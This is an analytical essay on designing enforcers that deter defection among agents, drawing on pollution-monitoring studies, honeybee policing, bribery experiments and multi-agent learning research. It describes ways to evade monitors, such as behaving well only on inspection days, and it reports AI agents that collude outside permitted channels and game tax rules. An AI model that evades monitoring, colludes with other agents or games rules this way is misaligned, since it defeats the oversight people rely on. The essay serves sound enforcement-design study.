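Suppose the temptation is 1, the penalty is 4 and the enforcer penalises half of all defections. Defecting would gain an agent 1 but lose it 2 in penalties on average, so it cooperates. Now suppose the agent can spend 0.3 to cut its chance of a penalty to 10%, perhaps by sending empty lorries to its spare slots so that they look used. The average penalty falls to 0.4, and the agent defects because it gains 0.3 after subtracting the penalty and the spending on evasion.

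If evasion costs $e$ and leaves a hit rate of $y_e$, the enforcer deters an evading agent only when

$$e + y_e F > g.$$

Raising the penalty above 7 would be enough if this were the only way to evade, but a larger penalty can also make a more effective method worth using. The next table adds a method that takes 0.7 from the agent's payoff and cuts the chance of a penalty to 2%. It shows the agent's average gain compared with cooperating.

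| Penalty | Defect openly | Pay 0.3 to evade | Pay 0.7 to evade | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.29 | Defect openly |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.28 | Pay 0.3 and defect |
| 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.22 | Pay 0.3 and defect |
| 8 | −3 | −0.1 | 0.14 | Pay 0.7 and defect |
| 16 | −7 | −0.9 | −0.02 | Cooperate |

Raising the penalty from 4 to 8 makes the agent spend 0.7 on evasion instead of 0.3, but the agent still defects. The enforcer catches 2 defections in 100 instead of 10, so defection looks rarer in its records even though it is just as common as before.

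The agent gives up once the penalty exceeds 15, but only if the enforcer never penalises cooperators. With a false-penalty rate of $x$, the condition becomes

$$e + (y_e - x)F > g.$$

If $x$ is 5%, an agent that has cut its own chance of a penalty to 2% is less likely to be penalized than one that cooperates, and a larger penalty makes evasion even more attractive.

Malik (1990) studied this problem for ordinary law enforcement in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*. If offenders can spend money to lower their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one, because the money they spend on avoidance is also a loss. This weakens the case for rare checks and heavy penalties, which assumes that offenders can't change their chance of being caught.

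Malik also finds that avoidance costs are a reason to screen offenders when it isn't worth deterring all of them. One way to do this at the warehouse is to sell permits for spare slots. The company in the example keeps 0.3 by evading, so it would pay up to 0.7 for a permit. Both sides would save the effort of hiding and searching. Selling permits makes sense only if a spare slot does little harm to the others.

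An enforcer can also keep the penalty at 4 and make evasion unprofitable. The cheaper method becomes unprofitable if it costs more than 0.6, or if the enforcer still catches more than 17.5% of the agents that use it. The more expensive method would still gain an agent 0.22, so the enforcer has to make each method unprofitable separately.

### Missing records

Regulators often rely on the organisations they regulate to keep the records. In the United States, local governments can face penalties for polluted air and also help monitor it. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for local governments that skip monitoring when they expect bad air. They compared when monitors shut down with when the same areas issued air quality alerts, which are based on the governments' own pollution forecasts. Accidental shutdowns should be no more common on alert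 days.

They tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. This sort of evidence shows a pattern over many shutdowns, but it can't establish that any particular shutdown was deliberate. An enforcer could use it to decide where to install better equipment, without penalising anyone based on it.

A harsher policy is to treat every gap in the record as a defection. An agent then gains nothing by hiding what it did, but honest agents are also penalized when their records go missing. If 2% of honest records go missing and the penalty is 4, each cooperator loses 0.08 per action on average. Adding a second recorder that fails independently, also 2% of the time, reduces this loss to 0.0016, because both recorders must fail at once. The builder can compare that saving with the price of the recorder.

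### Cleaner air on inspection days

Even if every inspection is accurate, an agent can evade a penalty by behaving well only during inspections. The best field evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which checks whether counties keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. Many monitoring sites run only one day in six, and the EPA publishes each year's dates in advance.

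*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to find out what happened on the other five days. The air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared when a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites that were monitored every day. Hardly anything else in a county runs on a six-day cycle, so the gap is difficult to explain without the monitoring.

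The gap varied with a county's recent pollution. It was over 7% when pollution had come close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. Polluters seem to have cut back briefly on monitored days, without making up for it on the others.

Zou also looked at who might be organising this. The EPA penalises counties for bad air, so local governments have a reason to get involved. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings asking people to pollute less were 10% more likely on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut back for a day. None of this proves intent in any one city, and the satellite measures pollution only indirectly, once a day at about 10:30 a.m.

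Monitoring every day closes this gap, but a site costs roughly \$41,000 a year if it runs daily, compared with \$21,000 if it runs one day in six. For about 600 sites, the difference is \$12 million a year, on top of the whole network's \$48 million cost. Unpredictable dates would be another remedy, but the EPA kept a fixed cycle partly because a random one costs more to administer.

For somebody building an enforcer, the 7% matters more than the 1.6% average. Most counties were in no danger of a penalty and had nothing to gain from evasion, which pulled the average down. A test for evasion should therefore concentrate on agents close to a penalty. It also needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the inspections, such as the satellite data. If the enforcer also bases penalties on that measurement, agents have a reason to adapt to it, so it is better to keep one source of data for audits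 alone.

### Moving income between tax years

Agents can also reduce what they owe by changing when they act. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes an early example from a simulation in which four agents, neural networks trained from scratch, gathered and traded wood and stone and built houses. A planner, also a neural network, set tax rates for each of ten tax periods and shared out the revenue equally. In this example, the most skilled agent earned a lot in some periods and little in others, and owed less tax than if it had earned the same total evenly across periods.

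The follow-up, *The AI Economist* (2021), found the same behaviour among high earners, but not when the simulation used a version of the progressive US federal tax schedule. The results differ because uneven earnings lower an agent's total tax only when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50. If the two rates are swapped, the first agent pays 20 and the second pays 50.

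These agents broke no rule, so this isn't strictly evasion, but penalties can create the same incentive. If the tenth defection in a month is penalized less than the first, an agent will concentrate its defections in one month. If the enforcer forgives the first few each month, an agent will spread them out to stay within the allowance. A penalty proportional to the number of defections removes both incentives. The enforcer can also judge agents over a longer period, though then the penalty comes later.

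In the 2020 simulations, the planner beat the next best tax policy by 16% on a measure that multiplies equality by productivity, even though agents gamed the taxes. The gaming may have lowered its score.

### Enforcement that needs no culprit

Social insects have lived with enforcement for millions of years. Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers eat most of these eggs and leave the queen's alone. Biologists call this worker policing.

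The bees can remove an egg without finding out who laid it. Dampney, Barron and Oldroyd reported in *Policing of adult honey bees with activated ovaries is error prone* that bees often make mistakes when they instead attack adult workers with active ovaries. Removing eggs can be very effective. In *Convergent evolution of worker policing by egg eating*, Foster and Ratnieks (2001) found that common wasps quickly removed all but four of 120 worker-laid eggs.

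An enforcer that can't identify the culprit could likewise just undo the act, for instance by cancelling unused slots whoever booked them. If it succeeds with probability $y$ and an attempt costs the agent $c$, a defection brings

$$(1-y)g - c.$$

With $g = 1$ and $y = 0.97$, the expected gain from an attempt to defect is $0.03 - c$, so defection isn't worthwhile if the agent loses more than 0.03 by trying. An agent that loses nothing by trying will keep trying. Bees do lose something, because a worker busy laying eggs does less for the colony and so for its relatives.

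Species with more effective policing have fewer offenders. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared nine species of wasp and the honeybee. Where workers destroyed a larger share of each other's eggs, a smaller share of workers laid any. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, add that in colonies with a queen, workers lay more eggs in species where they are more closely related to each other. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, workers lay fewer eggs in those species, as one would expect if family ties held them back. This contrast suggests that policing restrains workers more than shared interests do.

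The same review reports that about 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs in colonies without a queen, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with one. Deterrence probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a queen and her brood also directly suppress workers' ovaries. Estimates vary too, and *Anarchy in the UK* (Châline, Ratnieks and Burke, 2002) cites 5% to 24% for workers that activate their ovaries in queenless colonies.

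Natural selection adjusts bees' behaviour over many generations according to what has worked, so bees are more like simple learners than like agents that read the rules and weigh the odds of being caught. The models in *When Resistance Is Useless* support the idea that effective policing gives individuals less reason to attempt selfish behaviour.

Some attempts continue even under enforcement. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, estimated that workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in colonies with a queen. Almost none of these eggs survive to adulthood, so the colony functions even though workers keep laying them.

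### Eggs that pass for the queen's

In rare honeybee colonies, called anarchistic, many sons of workers grow up even though the queen is present. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, placed different kinds of eggs in normal and anarchistic colonies. Few ordinary worker-laid eggs lasted more than two hours. Eggs from anarchistic workers survived much better, in some trials as well as the queen's. Policing was also weaker in anarchistic colonies, where workers were less likely to remove worker-laid eggs of either kind.

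When an anarchistic egg survives as well as a queen's, the hit rate for evaders, $y_e$, has fallen to the false-penalty rate, $x$. The term $y_e - x$ in the condition above is then zero, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. The enforcer needs a test that distinguishes the two kinds of egg, or the disguise must reduce the evader's payoff by more than the temptation adds to it.

Châline and colleagues estimate that about one in 1,000 to 10,000 colonies is anarchistic. In the British colony they studied, at least 95 of 96 males sampled were workers' sons. All 96 came from a part of the hive that the queen couldn't enter, so the share of workers' sons in the whole colony was probably lower. The males had at least 19 different mothers.

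One worker bee did start a much more damaging case in South Africa. In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape honeybees from the south of the country to the north, where the bees began to invade the colonies of another subspecies. Martin, Beekman and colleagues (2002) found in *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* that the invading workers lay eggs in colonies that still have a queen, and that the host workers fail to remove those eggs. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, and all of the invaders descend from that one worker. Their spread killed large numbers of managed colonies.

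Software is even easier to copy than a Cape bee, so many agents can use one agent's discovery. Suppose discovering a way around an enforcer costs 500 and using it costs nothing. For an agent that expects to defect 100 times, that is 5 per defection, so it wouldn't bother if the temptation were only 1. If 1,000 copies of the agent can each use the discovery 100 times, the cost falls to 0.005 per defection. An enforcer that measures the cost of evasion for a single agent could therefore badly overestimate it for a large group. The enforcer has to find and block a successful method before other agents pick it up. Using several unrelated checks also helps, because a disguise that defeats one may not defeat the rest, but each extra check costs money and may produce more false penalties.

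### Leaving, or having nothing to lose

According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers, workers of two Asian honeybee species avoid policing by laying their eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen. Those colonies have stopped policing so that they can raise a last batch of males. In bumblebees, the queen does the policing, and workers sometimes kill her.

At the warehouse, a company could close its account before an audit finds its unused slots. If the penalty of 4 is due after the audit and nobody can collect it from a company that has left, the penalty won't deter a company that plans to leave. A deposit of 4, held until the audit is over, would. Honest companies have to pay the deposit too, but if they can borrow at 1% a month, it costs each of them 0.04 a month, which is little compared with a temptation of 1. A small company that can't raise the money can't take part, even if it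 is honest.

Deposits also help with agents that their owners will soon replace. Such an agent doesn't risk any future income by defecting, so the penalty has to fall on the owner. The enforcer could bill the owner directly or hold back the agent's last few payments until it has checked the work. If a penalty has used up the whole deposit, the agent's next defection would go unpunished, so the enforcer should require a new deposit before the next booking.

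A penalty can't deter an agent if its owner is bankrupt or out of legal reach, or if the gain from a single defection is larger than everything the owner has. In these cases, the only safe course is not to let the agent take the action.

### Agents that cover for each other

Collusion can defeat an enforcer that would deter any one agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated a case for the evaluation organisation METR, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents under test coordinated outside their permitted channels.

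Suppose a company gains 1 by hoarding slots and gives half of that to a neighbour that has noticed, in return for silence. The enforcer can offer a reward for reporting defectors. If the reward is 2.9, the neighbour does better by reporting unless it expects at least six more payments of 0.5.

The reward shouldn't be much higher than that. Two companies could stage a defection, with one gaining 1 and paying the penalty of 4 while the other reports it and collects the reward. Together they lose as long as the reward is below 3, or $F - g$ in general. Rewards can also attract false reports, so the enforcer has to check each one before it acts.

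Offering agents a reward to compete for only works if they have separate interests. Twenty copies of one system working for the same owner have no reason to compete for it. An enforcer should treat them as one agent, add up their defections and fine the owner for the total.

Agents can overwhelm an enforcer with limited capacity even without an agreement. Suppose the earlier enforcer, which can make only ten inspections per round among 100 agents, now has alarms that show which agents have defected. An agent that defects alone is sure to receive the penalty of 4, but if all 100 defect, the average loss falls back to 0.4. Defecting becomes worthwhile once more than 40 agents do it, so agents that expect widespread defection will defect too.

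The enforcer can prevent this by announcing the order in which it will follow up alarms. The first ten agents on the list then know they can't escape, so they cooperate. The eleventh can work out that nobody above it will use up the enforcer's time, so it cooperates too, and so does each agent below it by the same reasoning. But if ten agents at the top of the list defected anyway, or if there were ten false alarms about them, everyone below them would be free to defect.

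Collusion can also include the monitor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of Chinese cities, finds that air pollution drops around the time a city signs contracts with the firm assigned to run its monitoring stations.

### Whether evasion has to be impossible

Deterrence only requires that evasion leave an agent worse off than cooperating, which means that $e + (y_e - x)F$ must exceed $g$ for every method the agent could use. The commenter who doubted the 2018 planner had a stricter condition in mind, that agents be unable to get around the police. Honeybee colonies meet the weaker condition most of the time, although workers never stop laying eggs.

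This is still a demanding standard when the agents are capable. The builder has to know how much the most capable agent must give up to get around enforcement by the easiest method available to it, and that amount can fall suddenly when one agent discovers something others can copy. A safety margin helps, because if the best known method leaves an agent only slightly worse off than cooperating, a small improvement in the method would be enough to make defection the better option.

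Where a single defection could do irreparable harm, deterring evasion isn't enough. If one action in 1,000 is still a defection and each defection lowers the group's payoff by 10,000, the average loss is 10 per action, far more than the group gains from cooperating in any of the 2018 games. Some agents will also misjudge the odds or stand to gain unusually much by defecting. For actions like these, the enforcer needs action restriction, which makes the action impossible instead of penalising it. The commenter's demand that agents be unable to get around enforcement is then close to right.

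## Choosing the enforcer and limiting what it can demand

If agents can't get around an enforcer, they can't easily resist its demands either. The same threat that makes a company release its spare loading slots could also make it pay the enforcer a daily fee. Whoever sets up an enforcer therefore has to decide who controls it, how much it may take and who checks its decisions.

### How a learner comes to pay an extortionist

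The planner that Baumann and colleagues built in 2018 started by rewarding cooperation and ended up relying on the threat of a penalty. A commenter objected that this is implicit extortion, in which the extortionist harms the target whenever it fails to comply and waits for it to learn, without announcing a threat. The commenter argued that anyone who can use this method to teach a learner to cooperate can just as easily use it to teach the learner to pay protection money every day.

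The essay behind this objection calculates whether extortion is profitable. Suppose an extortionist demands \$100 a day from a learner. Whenever the learner refuses, the extortionist launches a cyberattack that costs the extortionist \$500 and does \$150 of damage to the learner. The learner loses less by paying than by refusing, so it learns to pay. But learners sometimes try another action to see what happens, and this one refuses one demand in ten. Over ten days, the extortionist collects \$900, spends \$500 on one attack and keeps \$400.

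The attack is a very inefficient weapon, since it costs the extortionist more than three times the damage it does. Extortion still pays because the extortionist seldom has to attack. If the learner refuses a share $\epsilon$ of the demands, the average profit per demand in dollars is

$$100(1-\epsilon) - 500\,\epsilon,$$

which is positive as long as the learner refuses fewer than one demand in six. A learner that refused two in ten would cause the extortionist to lose \$200 over the ten days. One that experimented only 1% of the time would be worth \$94 per demand.

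At first, though, the learner hardly ever pays, so the attacks would ruin the extortionist. The extortionist can avoid this by starting with rewards. For example, it might send back \$20 each time the learner sends \$10. Once the learner pays regularly, the extortionist can gradually cut the reward and introduce the attacks. The planner switched from rewards to penalties for the same reason.

More sophisticated learners have the same weakness. A system that builds a model of the world and plans with it would learn that refusing leads to trouble, so it would plan to pay. Organisations can be manipulated this way too. If somebody runs a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, the company may conclude that customers dislike changes.

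A target that recognises extortion can work out that giving in invites more demands. An agent that learns by trial and error can't easily discover this, because the further demands come long after it first gives in, when it has already adjusted its behaviour many times. The commenter expects agents that succeed in the real world to have some resistance to extortion, either because of how they work or because the law protects them. But an agent that resists every threat would also resist a legitimate enforcer, so it needs some way to tell legitimate enforcement from extortion.

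### Extortion, trade and the size of the penalty

One test, proposed in the discussion of the essay, is whether other people's expectation that you will pay makes you worse off, in which case the demand is extortion, or better off, in which case it is trade. People open hamburger stands because they expect customers to pay, which is good for customers. But if people expect you to pay \$60 to get a lock taken off your storage unit, somebody will put a lock on it. A sceptic in the discussion raised the harder case of a café that takes less care over your latte if you don't tip. Whether that is extortion depends on how carefully the café would make coffee if nobody tipped.

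In the 2018 Prisoner's Dilemma, a planner that expects both players to respond to penalties has a reason to step in, and each player then gets 3 instead of 1. By this test, the penalties are closer to trade than to extortion. But if only one player responds, that player cooperates with a defector and gets 0 instead of 1. An agent therefore has good reason to check whether the enforcer holds everyone to the same rule before complying.

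The enforcer could also use its power to demand a fee. Suppose it takes $F$ from any player that either defects or fails to pay. A player can always refuse everything, gain the temptation $g$ by defecting and accept the penalty. While the other player cooperates, this gives it $R + g - F$, where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation. A self-interested player won't accept anything lower, so the enforcer can't push it below that level. If players are to be at least as well off as under mutual defection, which gives them $P$, the penalty has to satisfy

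$$F \le g + (R - P).$$

In the 2018 game the limit is $1 + (3 - 1) = 3$, the same cap that Baumann and colleagues gave their planner. With a penalty of 3, the planner could charge each player a fee of almost 2, leaving it with slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. With a penalty of 5, the planner could charge almost 4, leaving each player with about −1.

This upper limit may conflict with the lower limit needed for deterrence, $F > g/(y-x)$. If the enforcer is right only 60% of the time, the penalty must be above 5 to deter defection, which is too high to rule out serious exploitation. Rare checks with heavy penalties have the same problem. An enforcer that inspects only 1% of actions and takes 200 from each defector it catches still knows exactly who hasn't paid its fee, so a dishonest one could threaten any agent with the full 200.

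The limit covers everything the enforcer can take from an agent in one round. An enforcer that can impose a penalty of 3 for each of ten demands can take 30 in total. Agents that can leave have further protection, because they will leave if the enforcer demands more than they gain by staying.

### Agreeing to penalties in advance

The commenter suggested that a better solution would use the gain from cooperation, so that an agent ought to be content with the outcome. If a society agrees that a planner may use force for this purpose, the planner's rules are laws, and agreeing on them is as hard as agreeing on any other legislation.

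Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts between artificial learners. Before a game begins, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents according to what they do, so whatever one agent loses, others gain. Any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract applies for the whole game. Otherwise, they play the original game.

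For example, the contract might say that anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out. In the 2018 Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates would then get 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, it would get 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better either way, so two self-interested players who sign will both cooperate. They have a reason to sign, because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. (The paper uses the same transfer in a game with slightly different payoffs.)

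Christoffersen and colleagues prove a similar result for any game where the players can see everything, provided they can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the group gets the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that also holds from each later point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The other agents won't sign a contract that leaves them worse off than they would be without one. The proposer can keep the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

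This also means that the proposer can take the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could ask for a payment of 2 on signing and end up with 5, while the other player gets 1, the same as that player would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers where fairness matters, though this may reduce the players' combined payoff. They also show that letting several agents make proposals isn't a simple remedy, because the group may then miss the best outcome. An agent can hold out for the payment it will get when someone else proposes.

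A veto protects an agent only if refusing leaves it no worse off than before. If the proposer could punish a refusal by cutting the agent's payoff to −2, the agent would sign a contract that gave it −1. The contract should be compared with what the agent would have had if the proposer had made no threat. The members' consent also doesn't protect outsiders, as when companies use an enforcer to hold a price-fixing cartel together.

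The experiments tested contracts in five games with groups of two, four and eight learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of every size reached the highest possible total payoff when they could use contracts. Learners without contracts ended up defecting, and so did learners that could only give each other gifts. A gift doesn't bind anyone beforehand, so it can't change which outcomes are equilibria.

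The harder games included one about overharvesting apples and one in which agents must clean a river before apples grow. Standard learning methods often failed here, especially with more agents, apparently because early in training the learners didn't know how well they would do under a given contract. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had agents first practise under random contracts, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way generally did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them. The exception was the harvesting game with two agents, who had so much room that they hardly got in each other's way.

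Another game shows why consent may require payment. An ambulance is stuck behind slower cars where two lanes merge. Each step of delay takes 100 points from the ambulance and 1 from a car. The group does best if the cars hold back, but their drivers would be worse off, so they wouldn't agree to a rule that only penalises them for staying ahead. They do agree if the ambulance pays them. An enforcer that only hands out penalties can't offer such payments, although it could fund them with revenue from the agents who gain.

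These contracts still need a good enforcer. The software changes the agents' rewards as soon as they sign, so they can't break a contract. The researchers therefore assume an enforcer that makes no mistakes, takes no bribes and sees everything the contract refers to. They also designed the contracts by hand, including the standard of conduct. In the harvesting game, for instance, they decided that an agent would pay the others whenever it took an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

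Clifton and Riché's *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* describes an arrangement with no outside enforcer. The people who deploy the agents agree beforehand on a measure of total welfare. Each agent then learns to maximise this measure and punishes the other if it seems to be doing something else. The punishment lasts for a limited time and should be only severe enough to deter. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents reached the best joint outcome, but pairing one with an ordinary selfish learner led to mutual defection. The guarantee that neither side gains by deploying a different learner holds only if the agents can verify each other's learning method, and the theory covers only two players.

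Agents or their owners may also turn down an enforcer that would help them. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* reports an experiment in which groups of people who tended not to cooperate earned very little under weak penalties and a lot under strong ones. These groups stood to gain more from strong penalties than groups of cooperative people did, but they tended not to vote for strong penalties. Whoever asks a group to consent to an enforcer should probably let the group try it first, because a refusal may reflect the members' dislike of penalties rather than what they would earn.

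### Promising payment instead of threatening

An outsider that can't penalise anyone can still influence a game if the players trust its promises. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider that can only offer payments and can't change the rules, forbid an action or take anything away.

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. If both choose the same provider, its speed halves. The table shows the payoffs to the first and second agent.

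| | Second agent uses fast | Second agent uses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses fast | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| First agent uses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The outsider wants the agents to use different providers. It promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does better with the fast provider, getting 13 instead of 4 if the second chooses fast, and 6 instead of 2 if the second chooses slow. The second agent does better with the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if the first chooses fast, and 12 instead of 6 if the first chooses slow. They therefore use different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

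Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. The cost is zero only if the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, as mutual cooperation is in the Stag Hunt. There, an outsider could promise each hunter slightly more than 1 for hunting the stag if the other doesn't. Hunting the stag would then be better whatever the other hunter does, so both would hunt it and the outsider would pay nothing.

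In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so securing cooperation costs 2. That is less than the 4 that the players gain between them, but somebody has to pay it every round. In Chicken, each player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator, so the cost is 1. Before setting up an enforcer, a builder should therefore find out whether agents defect out of fear or greed, because a trustworthy guarantor may be enough if fear is the only problem.

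A guarantor must be able to see what the agents do, and they must believe that it can pay. A promise of 10 won't work if the agents know the guarantor has only 2. The zero-cost result assumes that everyone's payoffs are known. Payoffs at the warehouse are private, and Monderer and Tennenholtz show that a zero-cost solution isn't generally possible in that case.

An outsider can do harm even without the power to penalise. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A rival that wanted to stop the hunters from cooperating could promise slightly more than 1 to any hunter who defects while the other cooperates. Defecting would then be the better choice whatever the other hunter does. Both hunters would end up with 1 instead of 3, and the rival would pay nothing because neither would be cooperating. The agents or their owners should therefore have a say in which outcomes a guarantor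 may promise to pay for.

### Enforcers that take bribes

An enforcer with acceptable rules may still apply them dishonestly. It could sell exemptions, letting agents defect in return for a bribe. If cooperators are safe from punishment, no agent will pay more than its gain from defecting, $g$, because it could cooperate instead. But if the enforcer also threatens cooperators, they will pay up to the penalty, $F$, to avoid punishment. Raising the penalty therefore lets an enforcer extract much more by threatening cooperators, but adds little to what it can earn from exemptions alone.

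Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes an experiment he ran with three colleagues. The 274 participants, from a Canadian subject pool, played in groups of four to seven. Each player received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. Every point in the pool returned 0.3 points to each player in some groups and 0.6 in others. A leader, chosen at random each round, could spend tax points on punishing players. Each tax point took 1 point from a punished player in some groups and 3 in others.

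In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader. For each player, the leader could accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing. Contributions to the pool fell by 25%. Leaders with the stronger punishment were about twice as likely to accept bribes. This makes sense because a leader got a full point from each point accepted as a bribe, but only 0.3 or 0.6 from each point in the pool. A strong leader could punish players who offered nothing, even those who had contributed to the pool.

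The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. With partial transparency, players saw how much the leader put into the pool. With full transparency, they also saw all contributions, all bribes and every decision the leader made. The table gives the changes in contributions, in standard deviations.

| Return from the pool | Leader | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of adding partial transparency | Effect of adding full transparency |
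|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Low | Strong | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| High | Weak | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| High | Strong | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency undid most of the damage when a strong leader oversaw a pool with a low return. When the leader was weak and the return was low, full transparency did nothing, and partial transparency made matters slightly worse. Muthukrishna suggests that transparency shows people what others do, so if most players bribe and few contribute, players learn that bribery is normal and what it costs. Publishing an enforcer's record will therefore probably help only if someone can act on it, and a full record seems much better than a summary.

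The leader changed every round, so none could build a reputation for honesty or extortion. A permanent enforcer might have more reason to behave well, but it would also have more time to teach agents to give in to its demands. Groups don't always need a powerful leader. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* cites field studies of the Turkana, a nomadic people who maintain large-scale cooperation by punishing free riders collectively, without great differences in power.

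### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly audit. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could already lose its licence for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

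Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
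- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some factories under the old system to check how honest the auditors' reports were. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, but 59% were above it when the colleges repeated the measurements. Auditors reported 73% of the readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

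The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of the soot and dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

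Because the factories got all the changes at once, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from paying its auditor on the side, and repeat measurements would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. They also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

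At the warehouse, the companies could pay for the enforcer through a common fund, and no company could choose or dismiss the auditor that examines it. An outside party could re-examine some of the enforcer's decisions. With a temptation of 1, no company would pay more than 1 for permission to hoard. If the outsider re-examines 20% of acquittals, the enforcer's operator should lose more than 5 for each sold acquittal the outsider finds. Random checks matter most for acquittals, because neither party to a bribe will complain. An agent that is wrongly penalized has a reason to complain, so an easy appeal process should uncover more false penalties than random checks would.

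### Payment for each penalty

The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for accuracy. A simpler scheme pays an enforcer for each penalty it imposes. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that this can do harm even when it increases punishment of selfish behaviour. In their games, one player received \$20 and either kept it all or gave half to a second player. A third player could then punish the first by taking \$5 or \$10 from them, and in some conditions earned a small bonus for doing so.

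In one experiment with 668 participants, people shared less when punishers were paid, although the condition for deterrence would predict slightly more sharing. Paid punishers punished 72% of selfish choices and 23% of fair ones, a gap of 49 points. Unpaid punishers punished 51% and 8%, a gap of 43 points. The drop in sharing came in the first round, before anyone had experienced a punishment, so it can't have been a reaction to unfair penalties. Alam and Rai think that payment makes a punisher's motives unclear, so people no longer take a punishment as a sign of what is right or trust that sharing will keep them safe.

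Their next experiment supports this. The computer punished every selfish choice and no fair ones, but told some participants that the punisher was being paid. These participants shared less in all eight rounds, and the difference didn't shrink. A rule that made it impossible to punish a fair choice raised sharing under both kinds of punisher, and more so under paid ones.

These results may not carry over to AI agents. Keeping the money gained a player \$10, and the largest penalty was also \$10, so a purely selfish player never had a reason to share. The penalties could only support a willingness to share that people already had. Agents that respond only to expected rewards lack this willingness, though LLM agents may have picked up something like it from human text.

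People also seem to misjudge the effect of payment. When 399 participants in the second player's position chose their own conditions, 42.5% picked a paid punisher, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose severe, paid punishers earned about 20% less than they would have without a punisher. A group's vote for an enforcer is therefore weak evidence that the enforcer will serve it well.

### When the enforcer is an AI system

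The commenter who objected to extortion expects that in a world with powerful AI systems, other AI systems will do most of the enforcing. The enforcer then has to be trustworthy too, and the commenter sees no meaningful difference between ensuring that and solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A participant in another online discussion argued that AI enforcement doesn't help much unless that problem is solved, because the police can't rely on an AI system that may not be on their side.

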